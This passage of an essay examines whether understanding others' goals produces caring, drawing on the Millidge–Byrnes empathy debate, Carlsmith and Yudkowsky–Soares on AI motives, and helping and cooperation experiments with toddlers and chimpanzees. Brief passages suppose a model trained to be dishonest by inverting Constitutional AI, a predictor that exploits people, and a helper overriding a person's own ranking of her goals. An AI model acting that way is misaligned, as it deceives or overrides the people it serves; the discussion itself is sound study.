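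Millidge proposes a way that understanding another's goal could motivate an agent to pursue it. A brain can't experience every situation in advance, so it learns a reward model, which predicts how rewarding a situation will be from the brain's internal description of it. The descriptions of "I am eating soup" and "Ana is eating soup" are likely to be similar, because learning every concept separately for oneself and for others would be wasteful. A reward model that has learned to value the first may therefore assign some value to the second by mistake. Millidge thinks that empathy begins with this mistake. His account predicts that we feel more empathy for those who resemble us, which he says is what studies find, and that nearly all mammals feel some empathy. He gives the example of rats, which won't pull a lever for food if doing so also gives another rat a painful shock.

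Steven Byrnes (2024) replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that a learning brain would soon correct the mistake. Tofu and feta look alike, but people who like tofu form a separate opinion of feta once they taste it. Similarly, someone who expects a reward from watching his friend eat tofu will find that he tastes nothing and is still hungry, and his reward model will learn to distinguish watching from eating.

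Suppose a man begins by valuing Ana's soup half as much as his own, so w = 0.5, and that the weight falls by a fifth each time he watches her eat and gets nothing. After seven bowls it will be about 0.105, and he will no longer think it worth getting up for the pot. I made up these numbers, and they affect how quickly the weight falls, but on Byrnes's account it would fall whatever the numbers were.

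Adults do have empathy, so Byrnes has to explain why it survives. He suspects that the brain has evolved a way to detect when it is simulating another person, and can then withhold the correction. In the comments under his essay, Millidge answers that people lose a good deal of empathy with age and experience. Where they keep it, he thinks the brain may check whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and supply a positive or negative reward accordingly. Both accounts are fairly close, since each adds a mechanism that preserves or reverses the feeling. *Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?* offers a related view, that people model themselves with circuits that first evolved for modelling other apes, so empathy is on by default for anyone who seems similar. But if empathy can be switched off for a foreigner whose feelings we still understand, understanding is not enough to keep it on.

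Millidge and Byrnes agree that an agent can understand what others think and feel without being motivated by it. Millidge calls the two "completely dissociable". He would expect any sufficiently powerful predictor to learn to work out what others think and feel, including one that uses this ability only to exploit people. Byrnes says that simulating someone can accompany any motive or none. They disagree about whether a mammal's brain needs special machinery to produce a caring motive.

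A person can also feel someone's distress without wanting to relieve it. If Ana's misery over the soup makes an onlooker miserable, he can relieve his own misery by fetching the pot or by leaving the room. The philosopher Jesse Prinz argues in *Against Empathy* that empathy isn't what motivates our moral judgments, and that other emotions, such as anger and disgust, are involved in them. He considers concern for others somewhat more useful than empathy, but still limited.

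### Training a system to act on what it understands

If a model already knows what people mean by "honest" and "helpful", its developers can train it to act accordingly instead of waiting for a motive to appear by itself. Anthropic's Constitutional AI works roughly this way. Developers write down a set of principles, the model judges its own answers by them, and training reinforces the answers it judged better. The model's understanding thus helps to produce its motivation, which the simple picture of a belief and a separate weight leaves out.

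But the model's understanding of honesty makes both honest and dishonest motives easier to train, and doesn't determine which one the training produces. The developers could keep the same model, principles and judgments but reinforce the answers it judged worse, using its understanding of honesty to make it dishonest.

It is an open question how much easier it is to motivate an agent to pursue a goal it already understands. Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, grants that a system can know what our concepts mean without being motivated by them. However, he thinks the concepts are more likely to end up in language models' motives because the models learn them early, from an enormous amount of human writing, before developers shape their behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares often compare AI training with evolution, which produced humans who understand that sex serves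 reproduction but use contraception anyway. Carlsmith objects that evolution couldn't have aimed our motives at genetic fitness directly, because until recently no human had the concept. He also points out that current models behave fairly well in situations somewhat unlike their training.

Carlsmith, who was about to start a job at Anthropic when he wrote this, is not very optimistic. He expects the motives of AI systems built with current methods to be strange in important ways. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the orthogonality thesis does not imply anything about which goals are easy to train, and that every method makes some goals easier to train than others. They think current methods favour complicated goals that nobody intended. Both sides therefore accept that an agent can understand a goal without being motivated to pursue it, but they disagree about how often this will happen.

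### Understanding learned among friends

Children learn about other people's goals mostly from those who feed them, play with them and comfort them. Tomasello and colleagues proposed that this understanding and the motivation to share develop together. If so, it may be artificial to ask what effect the understanding would have by itself, because a typically developing child always has both.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested how this might work without any special instinct. Where the young depend on others, other people's well-being often predicts their own, so a child could learn to value it. Byrnes doubts that such a lesson would last. As a child he learned that he must not drive, and as soon as he was old enough he drove without a second thought. He asks why a child who benefits from having happy parents should go on caring about them after leaving home. The commenter answered that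 being kind continues to benefit people in almost every environment, so they are right to keep doing it. That may well be true, but it explains a different motive, since a fetcher who brings the pot for personal benefit will stop when there is none.

Even if the commenter is right, an agent's motives would depend on the setting in which it learned about others. People also get to know others very well as poker players, interrogators and jealous siblings, and if understanding learned among friends comes with friendly motives, understanding learned from rivals should come with competitive ones. We couldn't infer an agent's motives from what it has learned about others unless we also knew how it had learned it.

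### Why understanding and caring often go together

In everyday life, someone who knows exactly how Ana likes her soup is probably fond of her, partly because caring about her gives a person reason to find out. Suppose a man thinks Ana is equally likely to be making soup or salad. Fetching anything is then worth −1 to him whatever his weight w, so he does nothing and gets 0. If he could find out for certain which she was making, then with w = 1 he would fetch the right thing and get 10 − 1 = 9. The information would also be worth 9 to a man with w = −1, who would use it to fetch the wrong thing, but it would be worth nothing to the onlooker.

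Knowing Ana well is a sign that someone has a stake in what happens to her, but it doesn't by itself show that he wishes her well. Usually he does, because she has more friends than enemies and talks about soup with her friends. She may still be right to trust a man who remembers the leeks, but her reason for trusting him depends on how he learned about them.

A program that forecasts Ana's shopping may have learned about the leeks from a thousand receipts because a supermarket wanted to order the right amount. It has no stake in her dinner, and its accuracy is not evidence of whether it would help her. In a language model that learned from human writing and was then trained to be helpful, understanding a goal and helping with it may well go together, but only as long as the training maintains that link. Ana would learn more about how much a helper cares by making the help take more effort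 than by testing the helper's predictions. If the helper puts a 96% probability on soup and nobody pays it to help, it will fetch the pot until the effort of the trip exceeds 9.2 with w = 1, or 1.84 with w = 0.2.

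## Helping another agent reach its own goal

If the fetcher brings Ana the soup pot because he wants her to reach her goal, he is helping her. The two don't need to agree on a plan, and neither needs to know what the other knows. Ana doesn't even need to notice the help. If the fetcher puts the pot on the stove while she is in the cellar, and she later assumes she put it there herself, he has still helped her. But they have no joint goal, since she doesn't know he is involved.

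If Ana wants a pot she can't reach, a man who moves it to get at the biscuits behind it, and happens to leave it within her reach, benefits her without helping her. Someone who brings her the salad bowl because he wrongly thinks she is making salad is trying to help but failing. Someone she pays to fetch the pot does help her, but psychologists are mostly interested in altruistic helping, where the helper gets no immediate benefit.

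Helping another agent requires understanding what it is trying to do and being willing to make an effort on its behalf. A child or an ape that does nothing may therefore be unwilling to help, or may not have noticed that anything was wrong.

### Dropped markers and closed cabinets

Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, tested 24 infants aged 18 months. A man they had just met ran into trouble in ten situations of four types. Each situation had a control condition in which much the same thing happened but he didn't need help.

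| Type of problem | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Object out of reach | He drops a marker and reaches for it in vain | He throws the marker down on purpose |
| Physical obstacle | He bumps into closed cabinet doors with his arms full of magazines | He bumps into the doors while lifting the magazines on top of the cabinet |
| Wrong result | A book slips off the stack he is adding it to | He places the book beside the stack |
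| Wrong means | He drops a spoon through a hole in a box and gropes for it, unaware of a flap in the side | He throws the spoon into the box on purpose |

Each infant saw five of the problems and the controls for the other five, so 12 infants saw each problem and 12 others saw its control. The man looked only at the object for ten seconds, then back and forth between the object and the infant, and finally said something like "My marker!" He never asked for help and never praised or rewarded the infants for giving it.

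In six of the ten situations, including at least one of each type, the infants did what the man needed significantly more often than in the control condition. Of the 24 infants, 22 helped at least once. They took 5.2 seconds on average to help, and 84% of the helping came in the first ten seconds, before the man had looked at them.

Warneken and Tomasello gave similar tasks to three human-raised chimpanzees aged three to four and a half, with a caretaker they knew well doing the testing. When she reached for something she couldn't get, all three sometimes fetched it for her. Out of 13 chances, Alex did so 5 times, Annet 9 and Alexandra 10. In another 13 where the caretaker didn't need the object, Alexandra fetched it 3 times and the other two never did. None of them helped reliably with the other types of problem, even after the researchers added two tasks that made the difficulty more obvious.

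The chimpanzees may have been less willing to help than the infants, or they may have been worse at seeing what was wrong. An outstretched arm makes both the goal and the remedy fairly obvious, while a man bumping into a cabinet could want several things. The infants also helped most with reaching. We would expect chimpanzees who were just as willing as the infants to help in fewer situations if they understood fewer of them.

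### Chimpanzees helping strangers and each other

The three chimpanzees knew their caretaker well, and people had rewarded them before for handing over objects on request. In *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children* (2007), Warneken, Hare and colleagues therefore tested 36 wild-born chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda with a man they hardly knew. A second person took a stick from him and left it where the chimpanzee could reach it but he couldn't. He either reached for the stick or only looked at it, and he either offered a piece of banana in exchange or offered nothing. The researchers tested 36 infants aged 18 months in much the same way, with a pen instead of the stick and toys instead of the banana.

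Chimpanzees and infants both handed over the object more often when the person was reaching for it, and the reward made no significant difference. Among those who saw the person reaching, 12 of 18 chimpanzees and 16 of 18 infants helped at least once. The infants needed less prompting. They did 77% of their helping in the first 30 seconds, before the person called their name, compared with 47% for the chimpanzees.

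In a second experiment, both still helped when the chimpanzees had to climb 2.5 metres to get the stick and the infants had to get past some obstacles. However, the researchers tested only those who had helped in the first experiment, and this time it made no difference whether the person was reaching. The researchers suspect that the chimpanzees and infants had learned earlier that the person wanted the object. If so, the experiment shows that they will make an effort to help, but not that they were responding to the person's need at that moment.

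The third experiment involved only chimpanzees. One was trying to get through a door to some food, and another, in a separate room, could release the chain that held the door shut. In the control condition, the food was behind a different door, so releasing the chain didn't help. Over the session, the nine chimpanzees who could help began to release the chain more often when it was useful (from 67% of trials to 89%) and less often when it wasn't (from 56% to 39%). They didn't beg for the food afterwards, and the researchers never swapped the roles within a pair, so the helper couldn't expect the same favour in return.

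Nine animals is a small sample, and the overall difference between the conditions was significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.025). The result still matters because two earlier experiments had found that chimpanzees did not bother to deliver food to one another. Warneken and colleagues point out that the chimpanzees in those experiments were busy getting food for themselves, and the potential recipients weren't struggling with anything.

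### Other explanations of early helping

The control conditions count against the idea that toddlers just like picking things up and handing them to people. The infants mostly left the marker on the floor when the man had thrown it there. When nobody was there, the chimpanzees moved the stick to the person's side in only 5 of 72 trials.

Toddlers may instead help because they have learned to obey and treat an outstretched arm as an order. Warneken and Tomasello (2007) gave three reasons to doubt this in a later study of 14-month-olds, *Helping and Cooperation at 14 Months of Age*. The infants usually helped before the adult looked at them or spoke. They also usually handed the object straight over, whereas an infant obeying a request might pick it up first and give it up only when the adult held out his hand. Finally, the adult's reach looked unlike the usual palm-up request, especially when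 he was holding tongs. Obedience also doesn't easily explain why 18-month-olds open cabinet doors for a man who hasn't asked them to.

Toddlers do not seem to help in order to get something. *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior*, a monograph on children's development, cites Warneken and Tomasello (2008) as evidence that rewarding toddlers makes them less helpful. *Why help others?*, a review of research on rodents and young children, reports that 20-month-olds were no less likely to help when helping meant giving up a game. It also describes a study in which toddlers lent an adult a treasured object from home, such as a blanket when the adult was cold.

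Enjoyment is harder to rule out as the reason toddlers help. Warneken and colleagues suggest that toddlers may enjoy seeing the other person succeed. That would still be helping, because someone who is pleased when Ana gets her soup presumably wanted her to get it. But if toddlers enjoy the adult's company and have learned to get it by handing things over, helping with the adult's goal is only a means to that company. The controls don't fully exclude this, since an adult who needs something may seem more likely to respond. A better test would be whether toddlers help someone who will never know about it, like Ana in the cellar.

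Toddlers' pleasure in helping may also grow out of their earlier experiences with other people, a view that *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* attributes to many current theorists. If so, helping is partly learned, but it can still come from caring. As the previous section's commenter on empathy suggested, a child can learn to care about something.

### Where the gap between apes and humans would have to be

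Self-interest alone doesn't explain what the chimpanzees did. They sometimes acted as if w, the previous section's weight on another's reward, was above zero, even for a stranger who offered nothing. So the 2005 hypothesis has to allow that apes can care about others' goals as well as understand them. The human motivation that Tomasello and colleagues proposed was a motivation to share, which does not include helping. For their hypothesis to be right, apes must be able to help while lacking the motive to share.

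Later versions of the theory explain human helping by proposing that early humans had to forage together and so had a stake in their partners' welfare. The critical review *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality* replies that chimpanzees help in experiments similar to those used with children, even when helping takes effort. If chimpanzees did not depend on one another for food in this way, such dependence isn't needed to explain the simplest kinds of helping, though it may help explain why humans help so much more widely.

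### Whether helping and cooperating come apart

If helping and sharing goals are separate abilities, some children might be good at one and not the other. Warneken and Tomasello's 2007 study tested 24 infants aged 14 months on both. In the helping tasks, 18 infants helped at least once, but the infants helped reliably only when the adult was reaching for something. In the cooperation tasks, all 24 could take a toy out of a cylinder while the adult held the cylinder up, but only 8 managed to hold it up for him. Fifteen joined him in a game of bouncing a block on a trampoline.

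Warneken and Tomasello found no significant association between how much an infant helped and how well it cooperated. They took this as tentative evidence that helping comes first and needs only an understanding of the other person's individual goal. But with 24 infants, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be significant on an ordinary two-sided test, and the largest trend they reported was 0.35. Holding a cylinder still while someone reaches into it is also physically harder than handing over a clothespin, so the infants' difficulties with cooperating could have come partly from timing and coordination.

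*Helping and Cooperation in Children with Autism* (Liebal, Colombi and colleagues, 2008) compared 15 autistic children with 15 children who had other developmental delays. The children were two to five years old, and the groups had similar nonverbal mental ages. Both groups handed objects to an adult more often when she needed them than when she didn't. In three of the four cooperation tasks, fewer of the autistic children succeeded. For example, 60% of them managed the trampoline game, compared with all of the other group. Liebal and colleagues suggested that autistic children may understand and help with other people's goals but have trouble forming shared ones.

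However, 7 of the 15 autistic children never helped at all, compared with 1 of the 15 others. Each child faced at most two situations where the adult needed help, so the measure is rough, but the result hardly shows that autism leaves helping unaffected. Autistic children who helped more also tended to cooperate more (a correlation of 0.70). This is hard to reconcile with the findings on 14-month-olds, and if anything suggests that helping and cooperating have something in common. In *Motivating Moral Behavior*, an exploratory study by Dunfield, Best and colleagues (2019), autistic children did little helping or sharing but comforted an adult about as much as other children did.

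Autistic children might do worse at cooperation tasks for many reasons besides a weaker motive to share. Liebal and colleagues mention difficulties with imitation and with understanding the adult's speech and gestures. When the adult broke off a joint activity, the autistic children did not make significantly fewer attempts to bring her back, though fewer of their attempts involved eye contact. *Being versus appearing socially uninterested* (Jaswal and Akhtar, 2018) challenges the assumption that people who appear uninterested in others really are. *Reward processing differences in autism*, a recent review, notes that unusual eye contact may come from anxiety or from a preference for attending to one thing at a time, though autistic adolescents and adults do report less social interest on average. Another review, *People with Autism Spectrum Disorder Could Interact More Easily with a Robot*,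 says that autistic people report more loneliness than others, which suggests that many of them want company.

The partner may also be partly responsible for the trouble. *The social self* describes an experiment in which pairs of autistic people passed on information about as well as pairs of non-autistic people, while mixed pairs did worse. Liebal and colleagues tested each child with an adult experimenter and never with another autistic child. Their study is therefore weak evidence that autistic people lack a motive to share goals, and it gives little support to an argument about what separates humans from apes.

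Satne and Salice (2020), in *Shared Intentionality and the Cooperative Evolutionary Hypothesis*, reject the division between helping and sharing. They think a toddler who hands an adult a clothespin already sees the two of them as a "we" and is contributing to a shared goal. On their view, sharing a goal in this simple way doesn't require thinking about what the other person believes, so even infants can do it. They cite an experiment by Over and Carpenter in which 18-month-olds helped more after seeing pictures of doll-like figures interacting than after seeing them on their own.

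That experiment shows that a hint of friendship makes toddlers more willing to help, but not that they adopt the adult's goal as their own. People also run more errands for friends than for strangers without sharing the goals behind them. Satne and Salice's view would also make the chimpanzees' behavior harder to interpret. If a toddler who hands over a clothespin shares the adult's goal, a chimpanzee who hands over a stick might too, unless the toddler has a sense of "we" that the chimpanzee lacks. The helping experiments don't provide evidence of that sense, so it would have to come from elsewhere.

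### Helping with a bad goal, and helping too much

Suppose Ana has high blood pressure and asks the fetcher for the salt, which is on a shelf she can't reach. He helps her make the soup she wants if he passes it, even if he thinks the salt is bad for her. If he hides it, he may be acting for her good, but he is hindering her goal. Ana may also want to stay healthy, in which case passing the salt helps one of her goals and hinders another. He would then need to know how she ranks them, and the simplest way to find out is to remind her about her blood pressure and see whether she still wants the salt. If she does and he still refuses, he is following his own ranking of her options instead of hers. Designers of machine assistants have to decide what their machines should do in such cases.

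A helper can also do too much. A fetcher who finishes making Ana's soup while she is on the phone has helped her if she only wants soup, but he has ruined her plan if she wanted to make it herself. Opening the box for the child who wanted to cut it open with her new scissors is the same mistake. It is easy to make because wanting soup and wanting to make soup call for the same help until the last step or so.

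Zeidler, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Children from six cultures reliably help their peers*, studied how 336 children aged four to nine help others of the same age. One child watched another play a game in which two problems came up. Some marbles spilled, which the player could easily pick up alone, and a box wouldn't open, which the watching child knew how to fix. Across the six cultures, the estimated probability of helping was between 0.75 and 0.88 with the box and between 0.45 and 0.76 with the marbles. Children helped with the box about as often at nine as at four, but the probability of helping with the marbles fell by 0.20 to 0.27 over those ages. Older children were also more likely to explain how to open the box and less likely to simply open it themselves.

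Zeidler and colleagues' results don't show whether the older children were letting their peers do what they could do for themselves or just avoiding the effort of fetching marbles. But when a helper isn't sure what the other child wants, explaining how the box opens is often the safer kind of help, because the other child can still open it herself or hand it over.

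## Pursuing a goal together: experiments with children and great apes

When Ana stops cooking halfway through, someone cooking with her will try to bring her back, but someone who was only fetching things for her will not. Psychologists have based an experiment on this difference. An adult starts a game or task with a child or an ape, then suddenly stops, and the researchers watch how the child or ape responds.

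When a partner stops partway through a task, someone with a joint goal should try to bring the partner back, because the partner was part of the goal. Someone who was only using the partner to get something should look for another way to get it, or give up if there isn't one. But some tasks need two people, so someone who was only using the partner may also try to bring them back. A man whose boiler breaks down halfway through a repair will ring the plumber and ask him to come back, but he doesn't share a goal with the plumber in any interesting sense. Much of the later research is about distinguishing these two reasons for calling a partner back.

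Ross and Lollis first used the method in 1987, with children aged 9 to 18 months. From about 13 months, the children made more noise when the adult stopped, and they sometimes took the adult's turn. But the children already knew many of the games, so the noise may just have been frustration, and a child who took the adult's turn may have been playing alone.

### Fifteen seconds without a partner

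In *Cooperative Activities in Young Children and Chimpanzees* (2006), Warneken, Chen and Tomasello used four new activities that each needed two players. Two produced a toy, and the other two were only games.

| Activity | What the players do | How the adult stops |
|---|---|---|
| Elevator | One holds up a cylinder while the other takes a toy out of it from the far side | Lets the cylinder drop, or withdraws his hand |
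| Tube with handles | Both pull at the same time to open a long tube with a toy inside | Drops his handle |
| Double tube | One sends a block down one of two tubes and the other catches it in a tin can | Keeps the block, or takes the can away |
| Trampoline | Both hold up a ring covered with cloth and bounce a block on it | Lets go of his side |

The researchers tested 16 children aged 18 months and 16 aged 24 months. Two adults demonstrated each activity, and then one of them played it with the child. In the third and fourth rounds he stopped for 15 seconds and looked at the child, but didn't respond to anything the child did.

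Every child tried at least once to get the adult to continue, for example by pointing at the opening of the cylinder or pushing the free handle of the tube towards him. The children communicated with him about the task in 60% of the interruptions at 18 months and 64% at 24 months. The older children used words more often, such as "Man!" or "Lift it". In the two activities with a toy, 30 of the 32 children also tried at least once to put the toy back after getting it out, so they can't have been interested only in having it.

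The chimpanzees were Alex, Annet and Alexandra, the three human-raised animals from the helping experiments. They were 33 to 51 months old, and their partner was again a familiar caretaker. Food replaced the toys, and a sliding door that one player lifted replaced the elevator's cylinder. With food, the chimpanzees cooperated quite well. All three took the food while the caretaker held the door open, and two held it open for her. None would play on the trampoline. Two threw a bell down the tubes, but mostly because the caretaker kept encouraging them.

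When the caretaker stopped, no chimpanzee ever tried to get her to start again. The table shows what the children and chimpanzees did for most of each interruption, with averages for the children and counts for the chimpanzees.

| Main behaviour | 18 months | 24 months | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves, or plays with something else | 23% | 17% | 8 of 22 |
| Tries to do it alone | 29% | 22% | 11 of 22 |
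| Waits in position | 26% | 22% | 3 of 22 |
| Tries to bring the partner back | 22% | 38% | 0 of 22 |

The difference between the species is large, but the children's behaviour is more mixed than the usual summary suggests. The 18-month-olds spent slightly more time during the interruptions trying the task alone than trying to bring the partner back, although Warneken and his colleagues wrote that the children seldom simply tried something else without him. This split is compatible with the 60% figure, because a child who pointed for three seconds and then struggled with the tube for twelve had communicated but mainly tried alone.

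The chimpanzees knew how to ask people for help. In other studies, the same three had taken a person's hand or given her a container they couldn't open. But Warneken and colleagues couldn't tell reliably where the chimpanzees were looking during the interruptions, so they would have missed a chimpanzee that asked only by looking at the person. They also treated touch differently in the two species. They counted a child who pushed the adult towards the apparatus as communicating with him, but they described chimpanzees in older experiments who had pulled a reluctant partner into place as using physical effort, not communicating. Those chimpanzees had pulled their partners only after many repetitions, so they still differed from the children, but by less than the 2006 article implies.

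Three animals is also a very small sample. If 60% of chimpanzees with this upbringing would call a partner back at some point in such a test, three chosen at random would all fail to do so about 6% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If half of them would, all three would fail 12.5% of the time. The result is therefore good evidence that young chimpanzees don't all call a partner back, as the children did, but poor evidence that hardly any of them would.

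### Partner or tool

The children might have treated the adult as a tool that had stopped working, a possibility the 2006 article acknowledged. Warneken, Gräfenhain and Tomasello (2012) tested this possibility in *Collaborative partner or social tool* with 24 children aged 21 months and 24 aged 27 months.

They kept the elevator and the double tube, and added two games that a child could also play alone. In one, each player pressed a lever to make a rabbit pop up, and in the other, each rolled a toy train down a ramp. The players said a short rhyme together to keep in time. A child who saw the adult as a tool would have good reason to call her back to the elevator but not to the trains.

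The children encouraged her about equally often in both kinds of game. At 27 months, they did so with gestures or words in 34% of the interruptions when they needed her and 31% when they didn't. At 21 months, the figure was 27% for both. With 24 children in each group, the researchers could have missed a small difference, but the simple tool explanation predicts a large one. The follow-up therefore rules out that explanation, or at least makes it much less plausible.

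The researchers also varied why the adult stopped. Sometimes she was unable to continue, for instance because she had knocked her train off the ramp ("Oh, whoops!"). At other times she was unwilling, and put it on the floor on purpose ("Well, no"). The older children encouraged her in 39% of the interruptions where she was unable to continue and 26% of those where she was unwilling, compared with 33% and 19% for the younger children. Warneken and colleagues argue that the children were responding to her intentions, since an adult who drops her train presumably still wants to play.

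That seems right, but it is weaker evidence of a joint goal. Giving the adult the train she had dropped counted as encouragement, but a helper would do the same. The toddlers in the helping experiments had already distinguished between a marker that a man dropped and one that he threw down. A child with a joint goal might well have tried harder with a partner who had abandoned the game, because she is the one who needs bringing back. Six of the 27-month-olds did protest, and only when the adult was unwilling, but protests occurred in just 6% of those interruptions.

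A child may also call an adult back because playing in company is more fun. The child then wants the adult's company and isn't just using the adult as a tool, but needn't care whether the adult has the same goal. Warneken and colleagues mention a similar complication from an earlier experiment, in which young children tended to encourage an adult to continue even when the two had never agreed to play together.

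### When one partner gets her reward first

Suppose two cooks agree to make two bowls of soup, and one bowl is ready before the other. A cook who wanted only her own dinner can take it and leave, but if she wanted them both to eat, she still has to help make the second bowl.

Hamann, Warneken and Tomasello (2012), in *Children's Developing Commitments to Joint Goals*, had 48 children aged two and a half or three and a half work in pairs on an apparatus. One child could get her reward early, but her partner would get nothing unless she carried on. The three-and-a-half-year-olds readily carried on. The two-and-a-half-year-olds did not, although a second experiment confirmed that they understood how the task worked. The older children were less ready to help in a control condition where the two had not been collaborating.

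The control matters because a kind child might help an unlucky one anyway. If the children had only been helping, working together beforehand should have made little difference. Collaboration apparently gave the older children another reason to continue. In a similar experiment by Greenberg and colleagues, cited in the 2012 follow-up, chimpanzees did not stay committed after getting their own reward.

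If much younger children already have joint goals, it is puzzling that two-and-a-half-year-olds leave early. Tomasello's group thinks that joint goals develop first and a sense of obligation to the partner later. If so, a child can have a joint goal and still leave once she has her reward. But then a chimpanzee that leaves could also have had a joint goal, so the comparison can't show that it didn't. Alternatively, the younger children's goals may never have been fully joint, in which case the interruption test is less informative about toddlers than it seemed.

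### Dividing what they have won

In a 2011 experiment, the same group found that children share more equally after working together, while chimpanzees do not. National Geographic's *Children share when they work together chimps do not* quotes one of the researchers as saying that the children were eager to keep their marbles whenever they hadn't collaborated, so it is unlikely that they shared because they didn't care about marbles. The Association for Psychological Science's *Young Children Choose to Share Prizes After Working Together* describes another experiment, in which pairs of children had to cooperate to get gummy bears or stickers piled on a board, and also chose to share them.

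Agreeing to work together doesn't always lead children to share rewards more equally. In *Three-Year-Olds’ Understanding of the Consequences of Joint Commitments*, Gräfenhain, Carpenter and Tomasello (2013) had some three-year-olds agree to do a puzzle with a puppet, while in other pairs the child and the puppet each did their own. The children who had agreed to work together were more likely to wait for the puppet and help it, but they didn't clearly differ from the others in how equally they divided the rewards.

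People may also share for selfish reasons. Partners can take turns when only one of them can have the reward each time they work together. Melis and her colleagues reported in 2016 that chimpanzees don't take turns, so their collaboration tends to break down. They added that turn-taking requires no concern for the partner. It is enough to realise that a partner who never gets anything will stop working. A cook might give Ana half the soup because they made it together, or because he wants her to chop the onions again tomorrow.

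### Choosing company

In *Children, but not chimpanzees, prefer to collaborate* (2011), Rekers, Haun and Tomasello tested whether children and chimpanzees would work with a partner when they didn't need one. They could get food by pulling both ends of a rope themselves, or by pulling one end while a partner pulled the other. According to the Max Planck Society's *Children prefer cooperation* (2011), three-year-olds chose to work with the partner 78% of the time. Chimpanzees at a Congolese sanctuary did so 58% of the time, which was not clearly different from chance.

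In this experiment the partner got food whether or not he pulled, so the children may have disliked seeing somebody rewarded for doing nothing. BlueSci (2011), a student science magazine, describes a second experiment in which the child never saw the partner get anything. The children still chose to collaborate 81% of the time.

The study tested 24 children and 12 chimpanzees, according to ABC News' *Teamwork Helps Kids Succeed Where Chimps Fail, Scientists Say* (2011). With so few chimpanzees, it could easily have missed a mild preference for company behind the 58% figure. Liking company is also different from sharing a goal. Two people who would rather work alone can still form a joint goal to move a piano, and a child can enjoy pulling a rope next to someone without caring what that person wants.

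*Differences in the Social Motivations and Emotions of Humans and Other Great Apes* goes further and describes apes' motivation to collaborate as purely instrumental, meaning that they use their partners as social tools. The rope experiment gives only limited support for this, because an animal with that motivation might be expected to avoid the trouble of working with a partner it didn't need, whereas the chimpanzees seemed indifferent.

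### Apes that bring their partners back

Other researchers have reported that apes do try to restart a game. Pika and Zuberbühler (2008) described this in bonobos playing with humans, and MacLean and Hare (2013) reported similar behaviour in bonobos and chimpanzees. Warneken and colleagues (2012) acknowledged that some primates will sometimes encourage a reluctant partner to resume a social activity, and this was one of their reasons for wanting a stricter test.

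*Potential evidence of reengagement attempts following interruptions of a triadic social game* (Heesen, Bangerter and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent experiment with a triadic game, in which two partners interact over an object. People used a garden hose to play tug-of-war with 13 adult bonobos, 5 infant bonobos and 5 adult chimpanzees. After a few pulls back and forth, the human partner dropped the hose and stood still, either facing the ape or with their back turned.

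More than 60% of the adult apes signalled to the person the first time this happened. Many also did something related to the game, such as handing back the hose. The infants never signalled on their first trial and rarely did so later. When they did, they mostly touched the person.

Heesen and colleagues suggest that age may explain why the chimpanzees in the 2006 experiment never tried to bring a partner back into the game. The infant bonobos were between two and a half and four and a half years old, almost exactly the age of Alex, Annet and Alexandra. If apes learn to restart a game only later, the 2006 experiment compared children who could already do this with chimpanzees who were still too young to.

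The age comparison has its own problems, though. There were only five infants, all orphans, and in most trials they played inside a cage with the human who was raising them. The adults played through mesh, which made touching harder. An infant bonobo that touches its surrogate mother may want comfort rather than the hose. Even if age is the explanation, children still restart games at 18 months, so there would be a difference in development to explain.

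It is also unclear what the adult apes wanted. Nobody can play tug-of-war alone, so they may have needed the person as a child needs someone to hold up the elevator. Heesen and colleagues point out that an adult ape is much stronger than a human and has to hold back to keep the game going, which suggests that the apes were adjusting to their partner. But people also pull gently on a toy that might break, so gentle pulling alone doesn't show this. The researchers had planned a condition with a clumsy player, which might have helped show how the apes saw their partner, but they couldn't carry it out consistently or often enough to analyse it.

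Interruptions by humans may be a poor guide to how apes treat each other. Heesen, Zuberbühler and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence of joint commitment in great apes' natural joint actions*, therefore studied interruptions that arose naturally while apes were grooming or playing together, and interpreted the apes' behavior as evidence of joint commitment. Tomasello (2022), in *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans*, replies that a bonobo may resume grooming because it wants to continue, not because it is committed to its partner.

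That is a reasonable reply, but it applies to toddlers as well. A preference for carrying on would also explain why an 18-month-old points at the cylinder, yet Tomasello's group counted the pointing as evidence of a shared goal. If we apply the same standard to both species, the strongest evidence that humans are different comes from children of about three and over who carry on for a partner's sake.

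### Hunting in the Taï forest

In a commentary published with *Understanding and sharing intentions*, the primatologist Christophe Boesch argued that the 2005 hypothesis ignored what chimpanzees do in the wild. He cited observations of chimpanzees hunting monkeys in the Taï forest in Ivory Coast, where the chimpanzees took four different roles in 77% of the 274 group hunts that researchers followed. A driver slowly pushes the monkeys in one direction. Blockers climb trees to stop them from scattering, a chaser runs after them, and an ambusher climbs ahead to close the trap. Most hunters can play most of the roles, and they sometimes change roles during a hunt.

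Boesch's main argument is based on who gets the meat. Drivers make only 1% of captures and get about a third as much meat as captors, while individuals following the hunt from the ground make 81% of captures. Boesch says a selfish chimpanzee should therefore wait on the ground or become an ambusher, since good ambushers get as much meat as captors. Yet the Taï chimpanzees hunt about 250 times a year, and some of them act as drivers. He compares them to a football team, in which defenders rarely score but play for the team's result.

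A selfish chimpanzee might drive even though captors get more meat than drivers, because driving can make the hunt more likely to succeed. Suppose a captor gets 3 pieces of meat and a driver gets 1, and that driving raises the chance of a capture from 10% to 70%. If nobody else will drive, a chimpanzee that drives can expect 0.7 pieces. If it waits, it can expect at most 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 pieces, even if it makes every capture.

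Boesch's argument is stronger when another chimpanzee is willing to drive. Waiting could then be worth up to 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 pieces, so each chimpanzee would prefer to leave the driving to someone else. Selfish hunters should often wait for each other, though one that was hungry enough might still go first.

Tomasello and Carpenter answered in 2007 that each hunter may be pursuing its own goal while reacting to what the others do. Tomasello later added that one animal may take the risk of starting and the others may follow, as chimpanzees did in a laboratory coordination game. Hunting takes considerable skill under either explanation. A chimpanzee that keeps track of the monkey and several hunters at once clearly understands a good deal about what others are doing.

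Boesch claimed only that the observations are compatible with shared goals, and conceded that no one had seen chimpanzees plan a hunt in advance. The observations seem compatible with individual goals too. Seeing what the other hunters do when a blocker gives up halfway through a hunt would help distinguish these possibilities, since this would be close to a natural interruption test.

### Who the partners are

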